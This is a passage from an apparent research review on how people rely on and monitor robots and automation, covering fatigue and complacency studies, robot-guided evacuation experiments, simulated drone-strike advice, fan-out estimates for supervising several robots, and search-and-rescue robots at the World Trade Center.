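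Tired participants were somewhat worse at telling their good judgments from their bad ones, a less visible change that may matter more for delegation. They rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, in every object they reported. Their confidence in correct reports stayed the same, but their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 when rested to 2.5 in the last session. The evidence is only moderate (a Bayes factor of 3.2).

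Lee argues that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. If sleep loss lowers that trust and makes people more confident in their mistakes, tired operators should take work back from the machine, perhaps when they are least fit to do it. This would be underreliance, whereas fatigue is commonly expected to cause overreliance. Smith and colleagues' participants showed no sign of underreliance, but they were accepting or rejecting suggestions and could not hand over the search itself.

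### Fatigue in work with robots

Experiments with physical robots have mostly studied mental fatigue from a long task rather than sleep loss. In a study at Texas A&M University published in 2021, eight men and eight women used a joystick to guide a robot arm as it polished a metal surface along an S-shaped path. Before one of their two sessions, they spent an hour on a tedious memory test, watching for a dot to return to where it had been two steps earlier. In each session they worked with low assistance, steering the arm sideways and around the corners, and with high assistance, where the robot took the corners itself.

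The memory test raised average fatigue ratings from 2.1 to 4.3 out of 7, but fatigue slowed the polishing by only about 1 percent and had no significant effect on how closely people followed the path. Assistance had a much larger effect. With the robot taking the corners, people worked about 6 percent faster and strayed 0.4 rather than 0.8 centimetres from the path.

Participants rated their awareness of the situation lower when they were tired, and also lower with more assistance. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for both), and with 16 people the study could easily have missed a real effect or overstated a chance one. Participants also felt less tired with high assistance, and their heart rhythms showed possible signs of recovery. A robot that takes over the hard parts might therefore let a tired person rest but leave them less aware of what it is doing.

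In a later study from the same laboratory, *Physiological and perceptual consequences of trust in collaborative robots* (Hopko, Mehta and Pagilla, 2023), men and women did the polishing task with a reliable robot and an unreliable one, both when fatigued and when not. Fatigue again made people less efficient, women more than men. The unreliable robot made people slower and less accurate in their own control of the task, and it increased their workload and fatigue. The effects of fatigue and of an unreliable robot are therefore hard to separate in practice, because working with the robot can cause fatigue.

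People trusted the robot less as its faults accumulated. Texas A&M's *Tracking trust in human robot work interactions* (2022) describes recordings of their brain activity. Brain regions that worked together when the robot was reliable became less connected when people distrusted it, especially at higher levels of autonomy. The patterns linked to the robot's reliability differed from those linked to people's trust ratings. Mehta concluded that ratings alone are not enough to predict how operators will behave, which is consistent with the gap between trust and use among the Army aviators and the undersea searchers.

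The researchers decided how much the robot did and how well it worked, so these experiments do not show whether tired people would hand more of the work to it. They provide little evidence for or against Mehta's remark about overtrust. An hour of memory testing is also a milder and briefer strain than a night without sleep, and the participants could start to recover as soon as the polishing began.

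Peres and Murphy describe an overnight simulated disaster response in which drone crews made more skill errors in handling the drones' data as the night went on. In a real response, such errors can mean lost images or a second flight over the same area. The exercise suggests a decline in the crews' own work rather than in how they used the automation, though missions that grew harder overnight could also have caused the increase in errors. *Human-Robot Team Vulnerabilities under Fatigue during sUAS Disaster Response Simulations* (Mehta, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) examines how fatigue makes teams of people and small drones vulnerable in simulated responses.

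The effect of fatigue probably depends on the mission. Peres and Murphy explain that a mapping flight takes some skill to set up, but software then flies the route, leaving the pilot little to do. In a search for survivors, the pilot has to attend closely to both the drone and its pictures. A tired pilot may manage the mapping flight easily until something goes wrong, and then face the same sudden return to manual control that troubled the Berlin students. Light work can also be tiring. DroneLife cites a review that found considerable mental fatigue among people monitoring drones, even on short shifts.

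### Several days of short sleep

Rescue crews often lose sleep over several days, but the Berlin and undersea experiments each covered a single night. Researchers followed 16 experienced drone pilots for longer periods in the field, at Hurricane Harvey, Hurricane Michael and the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii. Peres and Murphy report that all of the pilots showed fatigue early in the deployment and never really recovered, even with regular shifts and sleep. After one day at Hurricane Harvey, the pilots were as impaired as someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, which is above the 0.04 percent limit for pilots of crewed aircraft.

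At Kilauea, the researchers used a three-minute reaction test and a wrist sensor over four days. Some pilots stopped taking the test because they couldn't fit it in, and all of them declined to rate their workload. If the busiest pilots dropped out, the results may understate fatigue. Reaction times and heart rate can show that a pilot is less alert, but not whether the pilot checks the drone less or leaves it in charge for longer.

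A single night without sleep might be a fair guide to the effects of several nights of short sleep, because a review of sleep and complex tasks by Clegg's group found that both impaired performance in broadly similar ways. Complex work suffered less than simple reaction and vigilance tasks, and the harm from lost sleep was about three times as great during the body's night as during its day. But the review covered task performance, and how carefully people check a machine may not follow the same pattern.

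The extra care in the Berlin experiment took effort, which people may be able to sustain for four hours but not for four days. It may also have depended on knowing that they were unusually tired. A student up all night for an experiment is well aware of it, but someone on the fourth day of a deployment may have come to regard the feeling as normal. If people could not keep up the effort or stopped noticing their fatigue, their checking would decline as commonly expected, only later. *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018) examined the strategies of people supervising small satellites on restricted sleep, which is closer to a deployment of several days than one sleepless night is.

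Whether an operator on the fourth day should use the robot or steer by hand depends on whether their monitoring or their manual skill has declined more. The Berlin experiment measured both in the same people, but only until eight in the morning.

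## Following a robot in an emergency

People who follow a robot out of a building in an emergency are complying with it rather than delegating to it, because they have no control over what it does. They can only choose between following it and finding their own way out, with little time to work out whether it is right. An operator who delegates a task to a robot from outside a damaged building can choose when to send it in and can usually stop it.

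Following a robot out of a building can be sensible. Evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, as the roboticist Alan Wagner notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, and crowding at exits can kill. A robot that sends some people to a quieter exit could save lives. But the robot could also be lost or broken, and an evacuee has few ways to tell.

### The Georgia Tech evacuation

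In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot that had already guided them badly. Their volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the study involved an emergency.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In the main experiment, it led 13 people straight to the room. It took another 13 into the wrong room first and circled twice.

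The participants then sat behind a closed door, completed a survey and read an article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had used to enter, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot's directions.

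The figure of 26 omits four of the 30 participants reported by the technology blog Ubergizmo (2016): two who never left the room and two whom the researchers excluded for unrelated reasons. Thirteen is also a small group from which to conclude that a robot's mistakes make no difference. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had led them astray, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18.

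The researchers then tested other failures with 16 more people. Five had a "broken" robot, five had an "immobilized" one, and six had one that gave incorrect guidance. For several participants, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the emergency, the robot that gave incorrect guidance pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit.

In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reports that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups must have too. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report that 27 of the 29 people who saw a failure followed the robot or stood by it, one more than Robinette's totals imply.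 Of the six people the robot directed to the dark room, at least four did not leave the way they had come in.

The dark-room result is better evidence of overreliance than the main result. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, and even the robot that guided people badly had eventually reached the conference room. Smoke also filled the hallway participants had entered through, so some might have avoided it without a robot. The experiment did not measure how many would have, because all 42 participants encountered a robot.

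### Evacuations on a screen

In the same group's computer-simulated evacuations, a robot's mistakes did make people less willing to use it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In one version, a $1 bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, participants had to imagine an emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

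The analysis covered 90 people in each version who had chosen the robot for the first maze. It led a third of them efficiently. For the rest, it either wandered or stopped somewhere that was not the exit. Here is how many chose it again:

| | Efficient robot | Failed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Simulated survival | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

After the robot failed, more people stopped using it when a simulated life was at stake than when money was. This fits the earlier finding that danger matters most when a machine can fail. Self-reported trust fell by about half in both versions, but some people in the cash version still used a robot they no longer trusted because they were curious or thought it was better than no help. The stakes may not explain the whole difference, because the robot in the survival version also had arms and emergency signs.

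*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) came closer to the Georgia Tech procedure. A robot led 480 online participants to a meeting room in a simulated office, either directly or in a figure of eight. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. The robot either led the way to an exit or stood and pointed towards another robot further along the route. For half of the participants, a crowd of animated people ran in the opposite direction. The percentages who followed the robot were:

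| Robot's guidance | Crowd | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the way | No | 75% | 60% |
| Led the way | Yes | 45% | 12% |
| Stood and pointed | No | 27% | 19% |
| Stood and pointed | Yes | 2% | 3% |

After a mistake, the share of people who followed the robot fell most when it led the way and there was a crowd to follow instead. Without a crowd, the drop from 75 to 60 percent could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The Georgia Tech participants had no crowd to follow, which may be one reason the robot's mistakes had so little effect.

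But that can't be the whole reason. The Georgia Tech robot pointed the way, and when people saw a pointing robot on a screen, only 27 percent followed it, even though it had made no mistakes and there was no crowd. So people in the real hallway were much more willing to follow robots in general, not just more forgiving of one that had made mistakes.

Details of the procedures might explain the gap. Just before the emergency, people in the simulation were asked whether the robot had guided them well, which would have reminded them of any mistake. They were also offered the robot as a guide, whereas the Georgia Tech researchers had asked participants to follow their robot. Some of the Georgia Tech participants may have thought the request still applied during the emergency.

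### Later evacuations in a real building

Wagner's group has since repeated the finding that people follow a physical robot. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. Overall, 95.28 percent followed a robot's guidance to a more distant, less familiar exit. (No whole number out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the calculation probably left a few people out.)

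A companion paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), describes one condition in detail. A remotely controlled robot led each person to a room and waited there while they read. Four minutes later, an experimenter triggered the alarms by hand, and the robot gestured towards the door and led the way out. Both available exits had signs, and 12 of the 14 people followed the robot.

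Avoiding smoke cannot explain this result, because the experimenters set off the alarms without smoke. But the robot had made no mistake beforehand, so the condition does not test whether people will follow a robot they have seen fail. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for harder tests with physical robots, such as changing the directions midway or having actors ignore the robot.

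Installing guide robots carries risks if people follow them this readily. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that evacuees might follow a lost robot or delay leaving to wait for one. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust and legal liability as reasons for robots to stay out of evacuees' way instead of guiding them.

### Why people followed

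The main explanations differ in what should change people's behaviour.

| Explanation | What should make fewer people follow |
|---|---|
| Overtrust: people overestimate the robot's ability | Clear evidence that it is unreliable |
| Authority: people obey an official-looking robot | Removing its title and markings |
| Safety: people assume that an experiment won't hurt them | A more convincing danger |
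| Haste: people have no time to think | More time to decide |
| Default: people take the most obvious route | Making another route just as obvious |

The simulations support part of the overtrust explanation, since people in them relied less on a robot after it failed. In the real building, most participants said they had noticed the robot's mistake, but they followed it anyway. They may have thought that a robot could have trouble finding a conference room and still know where the exits were. Afterwards, 81 percent said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this trust from having just followed the robot, so their answers are poor evidence that trust made them follow it.

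Researchers at Georgia Tech suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, but they did not test an unmarked robot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of a title on a screen. The robot had made a mistake, and a crowd was running the other way when it asked people to follow it. When it said it was an "emergency robot", 32 percent did, compared with 25 percent when it called itself only "a robot" and 22 percent when it gave no reason, but these differences were not statistically significant. When it said it knew the closest exit, 44 percent followed, significantly more than when it gave no reason. Useful information seems to have persuaded people more than a title did, although a large robot with flashing lights may have more authority than a line of text.

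Some Georgia Tech participants treated the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but felt no immediate danger. They rated the emergency low on realism. Wagner and colleagues point out that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. This is weak evidence against the explanation that people followed because they felt safe, since everyone followed and the study therefore couldn't show a difference between those who believed the emergency was real and those who doubted it.

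The default explanation has somewhat better support. Most participants concentrated on the robot and few noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. If so, Wagner and colleagues doubt that trust was involved at all. The crowd in the simulated office made another route obvious, and far fewer people followed the robot. But a crowd does more than draw attention to an exit, because it suggests that other people know something. A brighter exit sign in the real hallway would have been a better test.

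*The Development of Overtrust* adds that people may follow a robot to pass responsibility for the decision to it. The evacuation experiments did not test this.

An emergency may increase compliance with physical robots, but people also comply when there is no alarm. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. In another experiment, a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen of them thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those still let it in.

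### Robot advice in simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) examined how people respond to a robot's advice when lives are supposedly at stake but nobody is rushing them. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

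The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but it actually disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds regardless of what the pictures showed. When it disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their identification in 58 percent of rounds, and the 423 online participants in the second did so in 67 percent. Participants almost never changed their identification when the robot agreed.

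The robot's advice made participants less accurate. Their first answers were 72 percent correct in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent. Because the robot disagreed only half of the time, accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much.

Participants had reasons to listen to the advice, since they received no feedback and rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Those who changed their answers had initially been less sure, which fits Lee's findings on self-confidence. Participants could in principle have worked out that the advice was useless, because a competent adviser should agree more than half of the time with someone who is usually right, but few would have noticed in only 12 rounds without feedback.

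People who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. In the second experiment, they also rated its ability at the task above their own (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not only out of deference. But people gave these ratings after the task, so they may have rated the robot highly because they had taken its advice. The Georgia Tech reports of trust have the same problem.

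A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of the same robot. This makes it less likely that physical presence alone explains why the Georgia Tech participants were so compliant. But judging a picture with a robot's advice is quite different from meeting a robot in a smoky hallway, and no participant was in personal danger.

### Acute stress and time pressure

An alarm can both hurry and frighten people. A calm person who is hurried still has less time to look for an exit sign. Acute stress might narrow a person's attention or make them passive, even if they have plenty of time. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline makes evacuees concentrate on the single most obvious route. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, refers to "fight-or-flight instincts", but both are possible mechanisms rather than measured effects.

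The experiments combine threat and time pressure in different ways:

| Experiment | Threat | Time limit on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech evacuation | Smoke and an alarm | None set, but the alarm implied urgency |
| Virtual mazes | Losing a bonus or a simulated life | None, because people chose before the clock started |
| Simulated office | A simulated emergency | 40 seconds |
| Drone strikes | Simulated deaths of civilians | None |

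Time pressure alone does not seem to make people follow a robot regardless of its record. In the simulated office, the clock was already running when people chose, but after the robot had made a mistake, most of those who would otherwise have followed it went with the crowd, though forty seconds may have been long enough to think. In the mazes, the clock increased the penalty for following a bad guide but did not rush the choice, so the mazes provide little evidence about hurried decisions, even though the paper describes them as "time-critical".

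People can take a robot's bad advice even without acute stress or a deadline. Holbrook and colleagues let participants take as long as they liked and acknowledge that the task was not "particularly stressful". They suggest that a more demanding and threatening situation could make people trust a robot more, but they did not test this.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling real danger increases overtrust, and compares the Georgia Tech hallway experiment with the safer simulations. That comparison can't isolate the effect of fear, because the hallway experiment also used a physical robot and real smoke, and the researchers had asked participants to follow the robot. Given the low realism ratings, many participants may have been confused or hurried without being very frightened.

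Later work has only partly separated the two. *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* studied robot advice during problem solving and simulated driving, which involve time pressure but no evacuation. Its model predicted when people would take the advice, but less accurately when the robot made mistakes. In their physical evacuations, Nayyar and colleagues recorded whether people followed the robot, how they moved and what they thought of it, but these measures do not show how stressed people were.

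Researchers have difficulty making the danger more convincing because they cannot put participants at real risk. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual-reality system intended to help. Such a system could also give participants different amounts of time to escape the same fire. Heart rate would be a poor measure of fear if participants had to walk to the exit, since walking raises it too. An alarm alone may make people hurry, even without a countdown.

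## Monitoring the robot after the task is handed over

Once the operator at the void delegates the search, their job changes from searching to checking. They have to look at the right time, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and take over before it does harm. Checking can fail at any of these steps.

In the cost comparison, m was the chance that monitoring catches a robot error and corrects it in time. It is the product of the chances of succeeding at each of the four steps, so small weaknesses compound. An operator who succeeds 90 percent of the time at each step corrects only 66 percent of errors, and one who succeeds 80 percent of the time corrects 41 percent. With the starting values used earlier, the expected loss from delegating is 9.2 for the first operator and 12.9 for the second. The expected loss from steering by hand was 10, so the second operator should steer,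 unless their steering has deteriorated too.

### Looking, noticing and diagnosing

People can miss an error even when the evidence is in front of them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same simulated life-support system as the Berlin sleep experiment. Their results suggest three ways people miss a wrong diagnosis. Some don't check all the readings, some see a contradictory reading but discount it, and others look at the reading without taking it in.

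Incomplete checking was the main problem in the group's earlier experiments. Between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without verifying it properly. Only a minority of those who checked everything followed it. Still, a record of where an operator looked does not prove that they saw the problem.

In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004) found that noticing a problem is easier than diagnosing it. They studied a robot competition in Padua, where operators steered robots by remote control through mock disaster sites to find dummies. In 12 runs by the top three teams, the researchers counted 52 incidents in which a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the surroundings. They traced every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot's location, state or surroundings.

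Operators inferred that a robot was stuck when the video stopped changing or the motors revved, but they often could not tell what had caught it. The count of incidents is approximate, since only 71 percent of them were spotted by both of the people reviewing the recordings. These operators were steering the whole time, so someone who turns back to an autonomous robot after several minutes of other work would probably find it harder to work out what was wrong.

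### How many robots one person can handle

Looking at the right time gets harder when one person supervises several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many a person can manage. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including the time the operator spends working out what the robot needs. The estimate is:

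Robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the operator can help three others while one works alone, for an estimated total of four robots (60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4). If fatigue doubles the time spent helping each robot to 40 seconds, the estimate falls to 2.5, so in practice the operator can handle two.

The doubling is an assumption, but a much smaller slowdown would also matter. The sleepy students in the Berlin experiment took about 16 percent longer to order a first repair, and a similar increase in interaction time would cut the estimate from 4 robots to 3.6, which rounds down to 3.

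Neglect time depends on the site and the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that denser obstacles shorten it, and that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner. It also depends on what counts as acceptable work. A robot may move quickly towards its goal while driving into a dead end. In the void, a robot that drove smoothly past a survivor would seem to be working well.

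Estimates of how many robots one person can manage vary widely between tasks. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) estimated 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't, so one person could manage two of the first kind or one of the second. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, a number Olsen and Wood expected to depend heavily on the task.

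*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated how much of a person's time ten robots would need while learning to handle objects such as brushes and test tubes. Based on measurements of one robot at a time, the estimate was between 8.5 and 30.8 percent, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, one person could look after more than 30 robots even on the most demanding task. However, the paper notes that these averages put no upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait.

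Monitoring robots after handover is becoming more pressing in industry. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) expect that a single factory may operate hundreds of humanoid robots, and they list accountable human oversight among the unsolved problems.

### What the estimate leaves out

An operator working at the estimated limit has no spare time. In the example, each robot needs 20 seconds of help in every 80, so four robots keep the operator busy continuously. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly when people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. To stay below that level, the rested operator could handle two robots and the tired operator only one.

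The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. An aftershock could stop all four at once. If each intervention took 20 seconds, the last robot would wait a minute for help, or two minutes if fatigue doubled the length of each intervention.

Robots can also wait because nobody has noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones during attacks on air defences. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was not doing any other task. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

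Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

Robots per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example with four robots, an average wait of 20 seconds would cut the estimate to 2.5, the same result as doubling the interaction time. In the drone experiment, including the waits cut the estimate by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36 percent with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

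Another version predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions may not be reliable. The revised formula is also crude because it counts a robot's waiting time as the operator's time, even though the operator may have been helping another robot.

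Switching between robots also takes time, because the operator has to recall what each one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this time from the rest of an intervention. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drones, used the original formula to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15. It allowed five seconds for the pilot to understand the situation and about 33 seconds for manual control. An operator returning to a robot in rubble might need much longer than five seconds. Olsen and Goodrich also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has more to remember.

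*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that the estimate ignores false alarms, which take up an operator's time even though the robot needs no help. For all these reasons, the original formula gives an upper limit on how many robots one operator can handle, rather than a safe number.

### Complacency and competing tasks

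A person supervising a single machine can also fail to check it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than the others did. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Since they could spot the failures, the most likely explanation is that the other tasks drew their attention away.

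In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency largely in terms of attention. People are most likely to neglect an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that similar lapses contribute to automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an aid did not flag it, or follow its advice when it is wrong. They found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

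This explanation fits Sato and colleagues' finding that people looked at the gauges less when tracking was harder. It also means people can neglect a machine without believing it is perfect.

### When checking less is rational

Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, because checking takes time and a person with other work may be right to check a reliable machine only occasionally. To identify complacency, researchers need to know how much checking is warranted.

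Optimal sampling models estimate this by finding the interval between checks that has the lowest total cost. In a simple model, errors are rare and random, every check reveals any error, and harm grows steadily until the operator intervenes. Let k be the cost of one check, d the harm from each second that an error continues, and E the average time between errors in seconds. Checking every T seconds costs k/T per second. An error starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so the delay in catching errors costs dT/(2E) per second. The total cost is lowest when:

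T = √(2kE/d)

Suppose the robot errs once every 30 minutes, and one check does as much harm as letting an error continue for one second. The operator should check every 60 seconds. If the robot errs only once every two hours, the best interval is two minutes. It is also two minutes if the robot still errs every half hour but the operator becomes so busy that each check does four times as much harm. Errors would then continue for an average of 60 seconds instead of 30, even though the operator is not complacent.

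Researchers could tell whether people are complacent by comparing how often they check the automation with how often they should check it for their task. Counting missed failures, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, is not enough, because rational checking could also explain why their participants missed more failures when they had other tasks. It does not easily explain why participants were worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, because one of the constant settings was low and a rational person would have watched that automation closely.

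Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied an optimal sampling model to published data from a flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they improved over time. Growing complacency should have made their monitoring less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that it explained the poor monitoring. In their model, unlike the simple one above, the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, so a researcher's choice of model may affect whether they judge someone complacent.

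The simple model would also need to change for many rescue errors. If a robot brings down debris, most of the harm happens at once, and a check ten seconds later cannot undo it. The operator should therefore check before each risky movement rather than at regular intervals.

### Taking the task back

After noticing and diagnosing an error, the operator has to return to manual control. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, examined whether workload, fatigue and trust predicted how well people did this. They tested 204 students at the University of Western Australia on a simulated air traffic control task.

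Participants accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off as they left, and had to prevent any two from coming too close. Half the participants had higher automation, which resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft to a new altitude. The other half had lower automation, which highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the participant to decide whether to intervene. Each person completed three 30-minute scenarios containing 30 conflicts in total. In both groups, the automation missed the same six conflicts, which participants had to find and resolve themselves.

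Every three minutes, the simulation paused while participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. For each missed conflict, the researchers averaged the person's previous two ratings and compared the result with that person's own overall average. The table shows how the likelihood of resolving a missed conflict changed with each one-point rise above that average:

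| One-point rise in | Everyone | Lower automation | Higher automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times less likely | 2.02 times less likely | 1.51 times less likely |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times less likely | 1.71 times less likely | No significant change |
| Trust | 1.36 times more likely | 1.54 times more likely | No significant change |

These figures come from logistic regression, so they refer to odds. For someone who normally resolves 80 percent of missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1), a one-point rise in workload would lower the odds to about 2.3 to 1, or 70 percent, and a one-point rise in fatigue to about 2.9 to 1, or 74 percent. The two effects can't simply be combined, because workload and fatigue tended to rise together and the researchers analysed them separately.

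The trust result contradicts the idea that more trust necessarily means worse monitoring. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people who reported more trust may have become better at predicting what the automation would do. But people may also have reported more trust because the task was going well, which could also have made them more likely to resolve the next conflict.

The associations with workload and fatigue don't prove causation either. The statistical models did not account for which of the six conflicts a person was facing. If the harder conflicts followed busier periods, higher workload would predict failure even if it didn't impair people's monitoring. Fatigue could similarly predict failure if the later conflicts were harder.

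The results also differ from those of the team's previous study, in which 102 people used the higher automation. That study found no effect of workload, and people with higher trust responded more slowly. In the 2025 study, fatigue and trust had no significant effect among people using the higher automation, although the researchers found no evidence that the effects differed between the two automation groups. The figures of 1.75 and 1.40 are therefore evidence that a person's state can matter, but weaker evidence of how much it would matter for a robot operator.

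People with the higher automation took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but resolved about as many. This partly agrees with a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation lowers workload and improves routine performance but makes it harder to take over when the automation fails. Manzey and colleagues also found that people had problems returning to manual control, but only with the most automated aid.

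An earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe had the opposite result. People with the most automated aid took over better after it failed, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Practice effects complicate the comparison, as does time pressure, which differed between the groups because the most automated aid gave people a fixed time to veto its actions. Still, the experiment suggests that high automation does less harm to people's readiness to take over if they keep following what the machine is doing.

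### Busy people delegate more but may catch fewer errors

The Army aviators accepted more prompts to use automation when their workload was higher. In the air traffic study, people were less likely to deal with the automation's failures after their workload rose. A heavy workload gives people a reason to delegate to a robot, but it may also make delegating less safe.

Applying the air traffic figures to the void shows how large the effect could be, although a robot search is a very different task. If the operator started with an 80 percent chance of catching and correcting a robot error, a two-point rise in workload would reduce it to about 57 percent. The expected loss from delegating would rise from 7 to 10.5, slightly more than the 10 for steering by hand. But if workload also reduced the operator's own chance of searching correctly from 95 to 94 percent, delegating would again be the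 better choice, even though the expected loss from uncorrected robot errors would have more than doubled, from 3 to 6.5.

The operator may not realise how much less safe delegating has become. They can feel their steering become clumsy, but when they miss an error, they get no sign that their monitoring has declined. In Gao and Lee's model, trust depends on what a person believes about the machine's capability, so unnoticed errors would leave trust too high.

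Fatigue does not always have this effect, since the sleepy students in Berlin checked their aid more carefully than they did when rested. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. However, people often delegate a task because they have something else to do. If the operator sends the robot into the void so that they can organise the medics, organising them will take attention away from checking the robot's search.

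## Search and rescue in the field

The first known use of robots to search a collapsed building was at the World Trade Center in New York in September 2001. Operators controlled every robot remotely. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who led one of the four robot teams, explains why in *Trial by Fire* (2004). The rubble was more complex than anyone had expected, the sensors were limited, and rescue workers did not trust full autonomy. The robots that went into the rubble also had no interface through which a computer could control them.

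### The World Trade Center

Most of these robots were the size of a shoebox and had a cable that carried power and video. They went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, whereas a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. They could also enter spaces that were still on fire or too small for a person or a dog. They found the remains of several victims but no survivors.

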